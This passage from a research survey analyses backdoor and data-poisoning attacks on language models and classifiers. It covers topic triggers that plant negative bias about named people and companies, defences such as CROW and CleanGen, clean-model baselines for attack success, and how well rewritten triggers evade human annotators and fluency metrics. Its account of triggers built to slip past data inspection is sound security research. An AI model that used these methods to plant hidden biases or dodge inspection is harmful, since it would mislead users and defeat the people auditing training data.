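Das and colleagues conclude that topic triggers are generally better than token triggers at producing negative bias. But much of the topic triggers' lead comes from VPI, the only attack trained on GPT-4's replies, and Das and colleagues suspect it succeeds because that data is better. SFT used Llama's replies, as the token attacks did, and performed no better than those attacks. On a larger Llama model with 13 billion parameters, SFT averaged 0.21 and CBA 0.22.

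DPO's average is also misleading because its highest score, 0.61 for Biden with 5% poisoned data, came from a model too badly damaged to be a convincing example of hidden bias. The model's MMLU score had fallen to 21%, about what guessing would achieve.

None of the attacks meant to make the model more positive had much effect. The best result was 0.10, only 0.03 below the clean model. Das and colleagues found that the clean model assigned lower probability to the positive training replies than to the negative ones, which would make them harder to learn. The scale is probably part of the problem too, because it measures negativity, and a score that starts at 0.13 can't fall much further, however enthusiastic the model's praise becomes. The large positive effect that Yan and colleagues found for abortion suggests that this kind of bias is possible when the clean model is less favourable.

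CROW fine-tunes the suspect model so that its internal vectors change more consistently from one layer to the next, because triggered inputs tend to produce irregular changes. It removed most of the bias planted by SFT and DPO but hardly affected VPI. In some runs it increased the bias. For example, when VPI's training replies consisted of a normal answer followed by a slanted one and all the fine-tuning data were poisoned, CROW raised the negativity score for Biden from 0.45 to 0.67. It also made every model less capable, most of all those with topic triggers planted by SFT and DPO.

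CleanGen works during text generation. It compares the suspect model's probability for each token with that of a second, clean model, and replaces the token if the suspect model's probability is disproportionately high. This brought all five attacks back to about the clean model's level without lowering MMLU scores, but the user has to keep two models in memory. The test was also easy, because the clean model was the Llama model that the attackers had started from. A user who has that model and trusts it could use it instead of the suspect one.

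### How far a topic trigger spreads

A backdoor that makes a model reply negatively about OpenAI would be easier to notice if the model also replied negatively about every other technology company. Yan and colleagues therefore tested each poisoned model on nine related topics. The table gives the share of negative replies for the most similar topics and a few others.

| Poisoned topic | Tested topic | Clean model | Poisoned model |
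|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | Joe Biden | 0.0% | 44.5% |
| Joe Biden | Kamala Harris | 0.0% | 1.5% |
| Joe Biden | Donald Trump | 35.5% | 36.0% |
| OpenAI | OpenAI | 6.0% | 72.0% |
| OpenAI | DeepMind | 6.2% | 11.5% |
| OpenAI | Anthropic | 14.4% | 15.4% |
| Abortion | Abortion | 10.0% | 32.0% |
| Abortion | Euthanasia | 7.3% | 10.2% |
| Abortion | Capital punishment | 33.0% | 30.5% |

The bias spread very little. The largest increase, for DeepMind, was 5.3 points, and even that could partly be chance, since there were only about 200 replies per topic. In another experiment, the virtual prompt was an instruction to insert a harmless line into Python programs. The line appeared in 39.6% of Python answers but only 3.0% of Java answers.

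Most requests about OpenAI presumably contain the word "OpenAI", so the model may have learned to respond to the name rather than the topic. Yan and colleagues didn't test requests that describe the company without naming it. If those requests failed to activate the backdoor, the trigger would in effect be a token that users happen to type.

Other evidence suggests that models can learn more than a trigger's exact wording. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) studies models that become broadly harmful after training on a narrow set of harmful examples. Its researchers trained Qwen 2.5 14B to misbehave after an instruction about ducks. The model misbehaved in 17.5% of cases with the original instruction and in 23.8% with the phrase "it quacks like a duck". This result is compatible with the narrow effects that Yan and colleagues found, since the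 duck phrases are variations on one idea, while Biden and Harris are different people. A trigger could therefore cover many wordings and still be limited to one subject.

Poisoning all the fine-tuning data makes it harder to show that the bias is limited to the attacker's chosen topics, because a model fine-tuned only on negative replies may be negative about everything. Das and colleagues measured negativity only on the chosen topics, so their results at 100% poisoning don't show whether the bias extended to other topics.

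### Planted or merely learned

Suppose a language model gives hostile replies whenever a user mentions one supermarket chain, and fair replies on all other subjects. This looks like a backdoor with a topic trigger, but to apply the definition we need to know the correct reply y. If the chain has mistreated its staff, a hostile reply may be accurate. People disagree about what a fair description of a company is, whereas a film review usually has a fairly clear label.

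Comparing the model with a clean one avoids some of this difficulty. If a model trained without the suspicious samples gives hostile replies just as often, the hostility comes from the rest of the data and is an ordinary learned bias. The frequency of hostile replies doesn't show whether someone planted them. Without any poisoning, Alpaca was negative about Donald Trump in 35.5% of replies, almost as often as the poisoned model was about Biden, and it was negative about censorship in 52.2%.

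If removing certain samples makes the hostility disappear, those samples caused it, but whoever supplied them may not have intended it. Complaints from real customers could teach a model the same hostility as samples that a rival company wrote for that purpose. So whether the supermarket model has a backdoor depends on its history as well as its behaviour, and a user who sees only its replies can't tell. Yan and colleagues acknowledge a related difficulty with the term "backdoor". They write that their attack is, strictly speaking, "targeted poisoning", because the trigger is part of what the user is asking about.

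The same problem exists for images. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023), Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues pasted hats onto training pictures of cats, and a hat could then make a classifier mistake other things for cats. They also found that adding a tennis ball to a picture could make a classifier label it "tennis ball", although nobody had tampered with the training data. They argue that without assumptions about the data or the attack, no method can distinguish a planted trigger from a natural feature. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports similar natural weaknesses in several models, including one that processes text.

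Some planted backdoors differ from natural weaknesses in who can use them. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes a backdoor that only someone with the malicious trainer's secret key can use, whereas anyone might exploit a natural weakness. This distinction doesn't help with a backdoor that makes a model hostile when a supermarket chain is mentioned, because every customer who mentions the chain activates it, even if the attacker keeps the cause of the hostility secret.

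*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), a study by the security company CrowdStrike, describes a real case in the Chinese language model DeepSeek-R1. The model wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when the researchers gave no information about the client, and 27.2% of the time when they said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. This was one of 121 combinations of client and place, each with 250 answers, so chance may have exaggerated the difference. But CrowdStrike also found significantly less secure code when the instructions mentioned Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China.

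The code had nothing to do with politics, so the model's behaviour resembles a backdoor with several topic triggers. CrowdStrike doesn't know the cause but considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training the model to follow the Chinese government's positions taught it negative associations with these groups, which affected the code it wrote. By the definition used here, that would be a learned bias rather than a backdoor, even though users would receive the same faulty code.

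Someone with access to the training data could search it for mentions of Tibet or the Uyghurs, but finding none would not rule out an attack. Xue, Zhang and Xie (2025) showed in *SteganoBackdoor* that poisoned samples need not contain or even resemble the trigger they install.

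## How much of the attack's success the trigger explains

Comparing a suspect model with a clean one helps separate a planted bias from a learned one, and is just as useful when the trigger is a rewrite of the text. Suppose an attacker rewrites 100 negative film reviews in biblical English, and a poisoned classifier labels 95 of them positive. If a clean classifier labels 80 of the same rewritten reviews positive, the backdoor accounts for only about 15 of the attack's 95 successes.

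### The success-rate difference

Shen, Jiang and colleagues, in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, argue that researchers have overestimated rewriting triggers for this reason. Their argument runs as follows:

- A backdoor differs from other attacks because training ties a trigger to a target label. Errors that this training did not cause are no evidence of the backdoor's strength.
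- The attack success rate counts every triggered input that receives the target label, whatever the cause.
- Clean models, which never learned the trigger, also give many rewritten sentences the target label.
- The raw success rate therefore overstates the backdoor's strength.

Only the claim about clean models needs experiments, and the size of the overstatement depends on it. Shen and colleagues measure the backdoor's own contribution with the attack success rate difference (ASRD):

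ASRD = |ASR(f_p, T) − ASR(f_c, T)|

Here f_p is the poisoned model, f_c is a clean model of the same kind, and T is a set of triggered test inputs that both models classify. These are some of their results for BERT.

| Trigger | Dataset | Poisoned model | Clean model | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted token | SST-2 | 100% | 8.92% | 91.08 |
| Inserted token | OLID (offensive language) | 100% | 8.24% | 91.76 |
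| Syntactic template | SST-2 | 98.18% | 25.46% | 72.72 |
| Syntactic template | OLID | 99.19% | 3.76% | 95.43 |
| Syntactic template | AG News | 94.09% | 6.02% | 88.07 |
| Biblical style | SST-2 | 94.70% | 79.98% | 14.72 |
| Poetry style | Hate speech | 90.04% | 88.55% | 1.49 |

Shen and colleagues conclude that the trigger is not the main reason these attacks succeed. Their figures support this for style but not for syntax. On SST-2, the syntactic backdoor accounted for 72.72 of the attack's 98.18 points of success, about three quarters, and on OLID it added more than the inserted token did. The syntactic attack looks weakest against an LSTM on SST-2, where the clean model already gave the target label to 47.59% of the rewritten sentences and the poisoned model gave it to 93.08%.

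### Other measurements of the baseline

He, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation*, also tested clean BERT models on triggered inputs. They trained their poisoned models on data in which 20% of the examples were poisoned. QNLI, the last dataset in the table, pairs questions with sentences that may or may not answer them.

| Dataset | Clean model, rare words | Clean model, inserted sentence | Clean model, syntactic template | Poisoned model, syntactic template |
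|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 9.0% | 2.9% | 16.9% | 95.9% |
| OLID | 32.6% | 38.5% | 59.0% | 99.9% |
| AG News | 0.6% | 0.7% | 4.1% | 99.8% |
| QNLI | 5.4% | 4.2% | 3.9% | 99.1% |

The clean model misclassified rewritten inputs more often than inputs with inserted triggers on every dataset except QNLI, but rewriting did not cause all of these errors. *WeDef* (2022) notes that on tasks with two labels, a trigger that does not affect a clean model has a success rate equal to the model's ordinary error rate on the same inputs. The clean model in He and colleagues' study was 92.4% accurate on SST-2, so ordinary errors explain roughly 7.6 of the 16.9 points, and rewriting explains the other nine or so.

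The target label may explain part of the large gap between the OLID result and Shen and colleagues' 3.76%. He and colleagues tried to make offensive posts look harmless, and their clean model missed about a third of such posts even when the only change was inserted rare words. A model that misses many offensive posts may seldom flag harmless ones, so an attack that tries to make harmless posts look offensive could have a much lower baseline. Researchers therefore need to check that the target label matches before they borrow a baseline from another study of the same dataset.

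Shen and colleagues' baselines for style are harder to believe. Their clean BERT gave the target label to 79.98% of biblical sentences from SST-2 and 89.55% of those from the hate speech data. In their experiments for BITE, Yan and colleagues rewrote 1% of the training data in biblical style and left the labels unchanged. Their *poisoned* BERT gave the target label to only 17.0% of biblical sentences from SST-2 and 55.3% of those from the hate speech data. Kirci and Gursoy measured 28.0% on SST-2 with 2% poisoned. Training on biblical sentences with the target label should make a model more likely to give that label to other biblical sentences, so a clean model should score even lower than these poisoned ones.

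The AG News baseline is also suspicious. The dataset has four categories, yet Shen and colleagues report that a clean BERT put 83.27% of the news items rewritten in a biblical style in the target category. Rates of 80% to 90% on every dataset would be less surprising if they measured how often the model labelled the rewritten texts correctly. This is only a guess, but the style results need to be replicated before anyone relies on a difference of 1.49 points.

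The clean-model baseline matters most when an attack is weak. Yan and colleagues' syntactic attack on SST-2, again with 1% of the data poisoned, succeeded 30.9% of the time. If a clean model would have made the same errors on 16.9% to 25.46% of inputs, as the other two studies suggest, the backdoor contributed less than half of that success. On long IMDB reviews, when Kirci and Gursoy chose the samples to poison at random, attacks succeeded 81.7% of the time with biblical style and 6.5% with inserted words. Without a clean model's results, we can't tell whether BERT learned the style more easily or the style-transfer software erased the reviewers' opinions.

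### Applying the subtraction to CARA

Chan and colleagues reported how clean models classified CARA's rewritten sentences but did not subtract these rates from the attack's success rate. The table shows the difference for BERT with 10% poisoned samples on the SNLI and MNLI development sets.

| Dataset | Target label | Poisoned model | Clean model | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Contradiction | 99.6% | 54.5% | 45.1 |
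| SNLI | Entailment | 99.4% | 0.03% | 99.4 |
| MNLI | Contradiction | 99.5% | 20.8% | 78.7 |
| MNLI | Entailment | 99.4% | 0.5% | 98.9 |

More than half of the attack's apparent success on SNLI with the target label "contradiction" required no backdoor. Results were similar for the other two victim models, with differences of 46.0 points for RoBERTa and 52.9 for XLNet.

The clean model's rates for "entailment" are near zero because the details CARA invents can easily break an entailment but seldom create one. The trigger signature does not explain the asymmetry, because Chan and colleagues always pointed it away from the target class, which should make the target label less likely in both directions.

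A baseline near zero doesn't prove that rewriting preserved the original label. Rewriting could have turned a contradiction into a neutral example, and the baseline would not count this change because neither model gave the example the target label.

The Yelp attacks look strong even after subtracting the error rate of clean models. Those models labelled fewer than 10% of the rewritten positive reviews as negative, so the backdoor must account for most of any success rate close to 100%.

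### Why clean models choose the target label

Shen and colleagues suggest that the baselines may be high because the rewritten text is so unlike the training data that a clean model misclassifies it, or because the rewriting changed the correct label.

They measured the perplexity of SST-2 test sentences rewritten as poetry to look for unusual text, and classed 21.1% of them as unlike the training data. They did not report how often the clean model misclassified these sentences, so this does not show that the unusual wording caused the errors. Even if the clean model got all of them wrong, they would explain only 21.1 of the 79.45 points in the reported success rate for poetry.

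They looked for changed labels by using an automatic method for finding mislabelled examples and then reading the results. In one example, the rewritten sentence was "this is the great work of polanski", and the attacker's label, "positive", is correct for it. They printed four such examples but did not count the total. Two of the four are labelled "positive" and two "negative". This is odd because an attack normally has one target label, and it adds to the doubts about how they calculated the style baselines.

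Other studies provide better evidence that these attacks change a text's correct label. He and colleagues suspect that inappropriate paraphrases corrupt the original text in syntactic attacks, and human readers in You and Lowd's study agreed with few of the labels on such sentences. CARA's output also contains clear cases. One SNLI premise describes a woman in white and a man behind her walking with a sign for a pizza restaurant. CARA changed the hypothesis from "They are walking with a sign" to one that begins "Two women stand with a sign". A clean model that labels this a contradiction is probably right.

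### Where the measure can mislead

The difference can never exceed the share of inputs that the clean model did not already give the target label. If a clean model gives that label to 88.55% of sentences, even a perfect backdoor can add only 11.45 points. We can allow for this ceiling by asking what share of the remaining inputs the backdoor captured:

share captured = (ASR_p − ASR_c) / (100% − ASR_c)

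ASR_p and ASR_c are the attack's success rates on the poisoned and clean models. The formula assumes that the poisoned model also gives the target label on every input where the clean model does.

| Attack on BERT | Difference in points | Largest possible difference | Share captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARA, SNLI, target "contradiction" | 45.1 | 45.5 | 99.1% |
| Syntactic template, SST-2 | 72.72 | 74.54 | 97.6% |
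| Biblical style, SST-2 | 14.72 | 20.02 | 73.5% |
| Poetry style, hate speech | 1.49 | 11.45 | 13.0% |

CARA's backdoor succeeded on nearly every pair it could, so its small difference on SNLI comes from poor test pairs, not a weak backdoor. The poetry backdoor did badly by both measures, if its baseline is correct.

ASRD also ignores the direction of the change. If poisoning lowered a success rate from 60% to 20%, the backdoor would have failed completely, but its ASRD would be 40 points, the same as for a rise from 20% to 60%. Leaving out the absolute value would fix this.

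The intended trigger is harder to separate from everything else the victim model learned from the poisoned samples. If a model responds to the clumsy wording of SCPN's paraphrases, or to CARA's "waitress", ASRD counts that response fully as backdoor success. This is reasonable for measuring whether poisoning worked, but it doesn't show that the model learned a sentence structure or a concept. A better test of the syntactic trigger would give the poisoned model sentences that SCPN had rewritten with a different template. If the model also assigned these the target label, the template would not be the real trigger.

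A large difference can also hide a backdoor that needs no trigger at all. When Wei and colleagues used ChatGPT's default prose as the trigger, DeepSeek-14B added the attacker's sentence to nearly every reply, even when the support ticket was untouched. A clean model would almost never write that sentence, so ASRD would be about 98.5 points, though rewriting the ticket raised the rate by only one. Detecting this requires testing both models on both kinds of input:

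trigger effect = (P_triggered − P_plain) − (C_triggered − C_plain)

P and C are the rates at which the poisoned and clean models produce the target. If the clean model's rates are zero, the effect in this example is 1 point.

None of these corrections measures the harm to users. If a spam filter lets a rewritten scam email through, the recipient may lose money whether the cause is a backdoor or an ordinary error. Subtracting the clean model's errors would understate that risk. But if the rewriting removed the scam, "not spam" is the correct label and nobody is harmed, so the raw success rate would overstate the risk. The cause still matters to the filter's owner, because removing a backdoor will not prevent mistakes that a clean model also makes. Shen and colleagues suggest comparing attacks that rely on such mistakes with adversarial attacks, which need no poisoned training data.

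### Baselines in work from 2025 and 2026

Researchers still do not report clean-model baselines consistently. Kirci and Gursoy give their clean models' accuracy but not how often those models assign the target label to triggered inputs. The same is true of You and Lowd's main comparison, so their 10.9% success rate for plain rewriting on SST-2 could be mostly ordinary errors. Such errors are less likely to explain their best attacks, which succeed more than 99% of the time, unless the clean baseline was also very high. Wei and colleagues report false activations on ordinary inputs, which is more informative for a model that writes replies.

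*Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* includes a clean model's score for comparison, and two studies of other kinds of input also test clean models. *Adjustable Text-Guided Backdoor Attacks with Natural-Word Triggers on Multimodal Pretrained Models* (2026) tests both clean and backdoored models on triggered data. *Backdoor Attacks on Speech Emotion Recognition via TTS-Generated Poisoning* (2026), which uses artificial speech as the trigger, reports that the trigger had little effect on a clean model's decisions.

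*Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) instead reports how often poisoned models produce the target output without the trigger. Masked diffusion models generate text by filling in masked words over several steps. In most settings, the rate without the trigger was between 0% and 4%. For a backdoor that made LLaDA-8B comply with harmful requests, it was 18%, compared with 89% with the trigger. The researchers attribute the 18% to the model's own tendency to comply, which makes it part of the baseline rather than a false activation of the backdoor.

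## Whether readers and fluency scores notice the poisoned text

Even a trigger that works perfectly in tests fails if someone deletes the poisoned samples before training. Companies pay people to label and clean training data, so You and Lowd argue that an attacker's text has to get past human readers. Researchers often call such text "natural" or "stealthy", but they support these claims with evidence about three different properties.

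A text is fluent if it is grammatical and easy to read, and similar to the original if it says much the same thing. It is indistinguishable from clean data if a reader who sees it among ordinary samples can't tell that someone has altered it. A film review in well-written biblical English may be fluent and keep the original's meaning, but it stands out among modern reviews. CARA replaced praise of fajitas with "Food is good Thai fare", which has little in common with the original, but a reader who never saw the original can't know that.

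Someone inspecting training data usually doesn't have the original sentences, so how closely the poisoned text matches them matters little at that stage. It matters more once the model is in use, when a spammer, for example, needs to keep the same offer in the rewritten email.

### What the scores measure

Perplexity is the usual score for fluency. For a text of n words, it is

exp[−(1/n) Σ log p(w_i | w_1 … w_{i−1})]

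where p is the probability that a language model gives to each word after the words before it. If every word had a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20. A low value means that the words are easy to predict, which often goes with good grammar but doesn't require it. The value also depends on which texts the language model learned from.

Most other scores compare a rewritten text with its original. BLEU counts short word sequences that the two texts share, and ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both. For vector similarity, a neural network turns the texts into vectors u and v, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them, u·v / (||u|| ||v||). This score ignores exact wording. ParaScore, a measure of paraphrase quality, also relies on a neural network.

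None of these scores measures whether a text would stand out in a dataset. MAUVE comes closer because it compares the poisoned texts as a set with the clean ones. But when You and Lowd tried it on film reviews, nearly every attack scored close to zero on a scale from 0 to 1, and they considered the results meaningless.

### How natural CARA's reviews seem

The five people who judged the sentiment of 400 Yelp reviews for Chan and colleagues also judged whether each review seemed natural. The table shows the share that a majority judged natural and the perplexity under a language model trained on Yelp reviews.

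| Text | Judged natural | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original reviews | 96% | 25.9 |
| "Waitress" signature | 61% | 20.3 |
| "Asian" signature | 29% | 103.8 |
| Shuffled words | 5% | 6,127 |

Perplexity correctly separates the shuffled reviews from the rest and the "Asian" reviews from the "waitress" ones. But the "waitress" reviews score better than the originals, although people found 39% of the "waitress" reviews unnatural. Chan and colleagues suggest that unusual expressions in some original reviews raise the originals' average perplexity. CARA's decoder also learned from Yelp reviews and tends to produce stock phrases such as "The waitress was polite and attentive", which a language model trained on the same reviews can easily predict.

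These readers often noticed the concept that CARA had added. But they found nothing Asian in any of the "waitress" reviews, although they had in 11% of the originals. Adding one concept seems to erase others. For example, "Best Chinese food on town" became "Waitress was very professional and attentive!"

Suppose 100 of 10,000 training reviews carry the "Asian" signature, and five people vote on whether to discard each review as unnatural. Judging by these results, they would remove 71 poisoned reviews and about 396 clean ones. The remaining 29 poisoned reviews would make up 0.3% of the data, slightly more than the 0.2% the attack needed. With the "waitress" signature, 61 poisoned reviews would remain, or 0.6%, far more than the 0.05% that attack needed. So even having five people check every review might not stop the attack.

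### Human readers and the syntactic trigger

Qi and colleagues, who introduced the syntactic trigger, tested whether people could pick out poisoned sentences. For each of three triggers, they mixed 40 poisoned sentences with 160 ordinary ones from SST-2. Three annotators from a commercial company judged whether a person had written each sentence or a machine had altered it, and the majority's answer counted.

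The results are F1 scores, which combine precision P, the share of flagged sentences that were really poisoned, with recall R, the share of poisoned sentences that the annotators flagged:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The paper gives separate F1 scores for poisoned and ordinary sentences, from which we can estimate how many poisoned sentences the annotators found.

| Text | F1 for poisoned sentences | Poisoned sentences found, of 40 | Perplexity | Grammatical errors |
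|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted rare word | 72.50 | 29 | 302.28 | 5.26 |
| Inserted sentence | 86.77 | about 38 | 249.19 | 3.99 |
| Syntactic template | 9.90 | about 2 | 186.72 | 3.94 |
| Ordinary sentences | – | – | 224.36 | 3.51 |

The annotators missed nearly all the syntactic rewrites. Some of these are good English, such as "When you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure". One corrects the grammar of the original sentence, which begins "You might to resist".

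The low perplexity of the rewrites is less impressive because Qi and colleagues had already used GPT-2 to discard paraphrases with very high perplexity, then used it again to measure the rest. The number of grammatical errors does not explain which triggers the annotators noticed, since it was almost the same for the inserted sentence, which they nearly always caught, and the syntactic template, which they nearly always missed. The inserted sentence was identical in all 40 samples, so the annotators could recognise it by repetition alone.

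Researchers make similar claims for attacks that use style. Pan and colleagues report that LISM largely preserves a sentence's meaning and leaves almost no abnormality for detection algorithms to exploit, though a style that escapes these algorithms may still look odd to a person. *ChatGPT as an Attack Tool* bases its claim of superior stealth partly on three human assessments, and Wei and colleagues argue that style transfer looks less suspicious to both people and automated defences. However, the choice of style matters a great deal, and biblical English did badly when You and Lowd tested it on readers.

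### Ratings and outliers

You and Lowd gave seven students three tasks, the first of which was the test of label consistency. In the second, the students saw 20 original SST-2 sentences, each above ten altered versions, one from each attack, in random order. They rated from 1 to 5 how closely each version matched the original in meaning, and how closely it matched in grammar and style. You and Lowd then averaged the seven students' ratings.

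The third task tested whether the poisoned text stood out. Each page mixed ten clean sentences with ten poisoned ones, again one from each attack, and the students marked those that seemed out of place. After 20 pages they had seen 200 clean and 200 poisoned sentences. From their answers, You and Lowd calculated the attack invisibility rate (AIR):

AIR = poisoned samples missed / all poisoned samples from that attack

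They counted each student's answer separately, so each attack's rate is based on 140 judgements of 20 sentences. The students missed the inserted sentence in 31 of these judgements, which gives an AIR of 0.221. The table also shows the attack success rate (ASR) when the number of poisoned samples was 5% of the clean training set.

| Attack | Meaning | Grammar and style | AIR | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
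| Inserted sentence | 3.27 | 2.84 | 0.221 | 95.7% |
| Syntactic template | 2.10 | 2.69 | 0.379 | 80.6% |
| Biblical style | 3.69 | 2.19 | 0.364 | 99.6% |
| Tweet style | 3.83 | 2.81 | 0.543 | 95.9% |
| Plain paraphrase | 3.91 | 3.70 | 0.936 | 10.9% |
| Attribute: old-fashioned diction | 3.87 | 2.47 | 0.450 | 99.7% |
| Attribute: short, choppy sentences | 3.88 | 3.31 | 0.643 | 99.8% |
| Attribute: informal language and slang | 3.84 | 2.92 | 0.643 | 97.3% |
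| Attribute: emphasis on 3D technology | 3.32 | 3.02 | 0.721 | 72.0% |
| Attribute: conversational tone | 4.28 | 3.63 | 0.764 | 83.3% |

The paper also gives a second success rate for the tweet style, 88.2%, without explaining the difference.

An AIR of 0.5 could mean that a trigger is fairly conspicuous or that readers mark half of all sentences, poisoned or clean. To tell these apart, we need to know how often the same readers left clean sentences unmarked. You and Lowd therefore plot each attack's AIR against that rate and call an attack invisible if the two are about equal.

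The students noticed 62% of the syntactic rewrites, while the annotators in the earlier test noticed only about 5%. The students had just learned what poisoned text looks like by doing two other tasks. The rewrites they saw may also have been worse, because You and Lowd prefer samples that a clean model misclassifies, and these are often damaged. The earlier result is therefore weak evidence that the syntactic trigger can fool a reader who knows what to look for.

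Style seems to have mattered more than meaning for detection. Across the ten attacks, AIR correlates at 0.80 with the average style rating and at 0.50 with the average meaning rating. Biblical English is a clear example, as it preserved meaning better than the inserted sentence or the syntactic template did but had the lowest style rating.

### Hidden or effective

The plain paraphrase was by far the hardest attack to notice, but it hardly worked, and the two results are related. If poisoned positive reviews looked exactly like clean ones, adding them to the training data would be the same as adding more clean data, and the victim model would have no trigger to learn.

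We can make this precise for a page with equal numbers of clean and poisoned texts. Let P and Q be the probability distributions of the two kinds of text. No reader or program that judges texts one by one can expect to be right more often than

1/2 + TV(P, Q)/2

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. At a distance of 0, readers can only guess, but the victim model can't tell the texts apart either.

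The formula gives the best possible performance, which people may not reach. The victim model learned from 346 poisoned samples and could pick up a pattern that isn't visible in any single sentence. Attacks using "short, choppy sentences" succeeded 99.8% of the time, although the students missed the trigger in 64% of their judgements. Full biblical style was much more conspicuous, with an AIR of 0.364, and worked no better.

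The conversational tone shows that making a weak trigger stronger can also make it easier to notice. You and Lowd derived this attribute from the plain paraphrases and used Llama 3 for both. Asking for the tone explicitly raised the success rate from 10.9% to 83.3% and lowered AIR from 0.936 to 0.764.

On average, the single attributes had an AIR 0.156 higher than the attacks they came from. Nearly two thirds of that gain comes from replacing the fixed sentence about a 3D movie with an emphasis on 3D technology. Reducing biblical style to its diction raised AIR by only 0.086 (12 of 140 judgements), and reducing tweet style to its informal language raised it by 0.100 (14 of 140). Chance could explain both of these smaller gains, because the standard error of each difference would be about 0.06 even if all the judgements were independent.

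### How an ungrammatical sentence got the best scores

You and Lowd also automatically scored 2,000 pairs of original and altered sentences from each attack. The inserted sentence scored highest for similarity, although readers noticed it most often and rated it among the lowest for meaning.

| Attack | Readers' meaning rating | ParaScore | Vector similarity | ROUGE-L | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
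| Inserted sentence | 3.27 | 0.939 | 0.818 | 0.842 | −123.2 |
| Syntactic template | 2.10 | 0.911 | 0.690 | 0.508 | −196.5 |
| Biblical style | 3.69 | 0.883 | 0.577 | 0.194 | −270.7 |
| Plain paraphrase | 3.91 | 0.913 | 0.647 | 0.253 | −266.9 |
| Attribute: conversational tone | 4.28 | 0.905 | 0.669 | 0.280 | −289.9 |

Word overlap shows the reason most clearly. In one example, the attack turned "routine, harmless diversion and little else" into "routine, harmless diversion and I watch this 3D movie little else", which keeps all six original words in order. A common version of ROUGE-L is 2L/(m + n), where L is the length of the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, and m and n are the lengths of the two texts. The attacked text scores 12/17, or 0.71. The informal version, "It's just a chill, low-key distraction and that's about it", keeps the meaning well but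 shares only the word "and", so it scores 2/16, or 0.13.

Neural similarity scores can be high even when the wording differs, but an insertion still leaves all of the original content in place. A remark about watching a movie is close in topic to a film review, so it probably changes the review's vector less than it would change a news report's. The readers, however, had to make sense of a remark that interrupts another sentence.

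The syntactic template turned the same original into "If it's routine, it's not there", which loses almost everything the critic said. The readers gave this attack the lowest meaning rating, but its vector similarity is higher than that of plain paraphrasing. Across all ten attacks, the correlation with the readers' meaning ratings is −0.24 for ParaScore and −0.19 for vector similarity. Ten attacks are too few to show that the relationship is negative, but a useful measure of meaning should have a clearly positive correlation.

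Perplexity did no better, since all ten attacks that the readers had rated lowered it, including the insertion. By this measure, the interrupted sentences were more fluent than the originals. Suppose, for example, that the words of a six-word fragment have an average negative log-probability of 6, which gives a perplexity of about 403. Inserting five words with an average of 4 lowers the overall average to 56/11, or about 5.09, and the perplexity to about 163. The first inserted word is improbable because it interrupts the sentence, but the rest of a common phrase is easy to predict.

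The results also vary between studies and datasets. Qi and colleagues also used GPT-2, but found that an inserted sentence raised the average perplexity of SST-2 text from 224.36 to 249.19. You and Lowd report two different figures for the syntactic template, −196.5 and −154.8. On their blog data, every attack lowered the average perplexity by about 22,000. The most likely cause is a few clean blog posts with enormous perplexities. If so, the figure is almost useless for judging the poisoned text.

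### An insertion that fits

The inserted sentences in these tests were easy to detect because they had little to do with the surrounding text. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models*, tested whether a better choice of words would hide them. They attacked small add-on modules that adapt a language model to a task. For each of four backdoors, 34 students saw four clean inputs and one with the trigger, and picked the one they thought was backdoored based only on how natural it sounded, so guessing would be right 20% of the time.

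The students found one trigger, a demand in capital letters to see all the private items, 97.1% of the time in a text about a property dispute. When the researchers replaced it with "See official website for more details", detection fell to 44.1%, while the attack's success rate fell only from 82.0% to 79.7%. After similar rewording, the students found the other inserted sentence only 23.5% of the time, little better than guessing. Much of the reported advantage of triggers that rewrite the text may therefore depend on how clumsy an insertion researchers chose for comparison.

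The other two triggers were topics, Joe Biden and basketball players, and the students found them less often than they would have by guessing. A question about Biden reads naturally, so a reader can't detect the trigger by judging naturalness.

These students saw only one triggered text per question, so they couldn't notice the same sentence recurring. This setup is realistic for this attack because the attacker trains the module and the victim never sees the poisoned data, where the repetition would be visible.

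### Readers who know what to look for

The outlier test by You and Lowd is the most direct comparison of these attacks, but it used only seven students, one dataset and 20 poisoned sentences per attack. More students would make the detection rates for those sentences more precise, but checking whether the sentences are typical would require testing more of them. The dataset, SST-2, also contains very short texts. A longer review has more text in which readers could notice a style, and more content that could be lost when it is rewritten to fit a syntactic template.

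The students had also labelled and rated poisoned sentences in the earlier tasks, practised on examples with explanations, and knew that they were looking for tampering. Half of the sentences on each page were poisoned, whereas fewer than one in twenty would be in a real training set poisoned at the attack's rate. An annotator busy labelling sentiment would probably overlook many poisoned sentences that these students caught.

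Other features of the test made detection harder. Each page contained only one sentence from each attack, so the students never saw several biblical reviews together. In a real poisoned dataset, all the unusual reviews would share one trigger and, in a clean-label attack, one label. An inspector who grouped the reviews by label and read many of them might notice the pattern even if no single review looked suspicious. The researchers also restored normal capitalisation and spacing for readability, which removed any formatting clues that the training data might contain.

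Some researchers now use a language model instead of human readers. In *AutoBackdoor* (2025), GPT-4 scores how stealthy an instruction is from 1 to 5, based on whether it contains odd words, reads smoothly, stays on topic and has the trigger in a natural position. This is cheaper than hiring students, but the criteria mostly suit inserted triggers. A paraphrase in biblical style can be fluent and relevant, and it has no inserted phrase whose position could be scored. GPT-4 also scores each instruction separately, so it can't detect that hundreds of them share the same style.

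## Automatic filters for poisoned sentences

A company can't ask people to read a million training texts closely, so it needs software to find the poisoned ones. The case for rewriting triggers is that such software will miss them, and it rests on three premises:

- An inserted trigger is a local anomaly, a few words that don't belong in the surrounding text.
- Filters look for local anomalies.
- A well-rewritten sentence has no local anomaly, because the trigger runs through the whole sentence.

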